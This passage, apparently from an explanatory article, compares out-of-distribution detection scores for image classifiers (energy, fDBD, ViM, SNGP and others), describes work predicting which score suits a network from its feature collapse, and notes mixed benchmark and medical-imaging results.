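The energy score combines all the logits into one number that is high when at least one of them is high. CTM compares the direction of an input's features with those of the class averages, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the decision boundary. NNGuide adjusts the energy score according to the nearest training examples. Reconstruction error, Residual and ViM measure how much of an input's features lies outside the directions typical of familiar images. This part of the features is also central to Kang and colleagues' explanation of the drift towards a constant answer.

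None of the leading scores requires a smooth feature extractor, and all of them work on networks already trained in the ordinary way. fDBD is closest to the earlier radius formula because it also divides a gap between logits by a slope. But it does this only for the last layer, which is linear, so the slope is exact and the calculation doesn't involve the smoothness of the rest of the network. All these scores would still fail if the network gave novel images the same features as familiar ones.

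The comparison doesn't include DUQ, SNGP, DUE or DDU, so it can't show whether the newer scores are better. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and describes it as matching an ensemble in detection. That description is closer to the original results than to the later reruns. The survey also notes that SNGP can't capture the uncertainty between different solutions that training might have found, which is the uncertainty that shows up when separately trained networks disagree about a fox.

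Which score works best seems to depend on how the network's features are arranged. VGG-13's features had collapsed much more tightly around their class averages than the transformer's, which could explain why comparing directions with those averages worked well only for VGG-13. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this collapse to predict which scores would suit a new network, without any novel data. Their predictor, fitted to VGG-13 networks, shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for ResNet-18s. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single fixed score did, but someone would still have to pick it from the shortlist. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predictor's.

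Most of these tests use whole datasets of new images, which are closer to novelties than to isolated anomalies. *Expecting the Unexpected*, the 2023 paper behind the BROAD benchmark, covers several kinds of unusual input and found that detectors that do well on new classes are inconsistent on the other kinds. Medical results are also mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one comparison in which no score beat the classifier's highest probability across all sources of failure, and another in which feature-based scores did best. An odd X-ray may show a rare disease, a metal implant or a scanner fault, and a hospital can't assume that the best detector for the first will also catch the other two.
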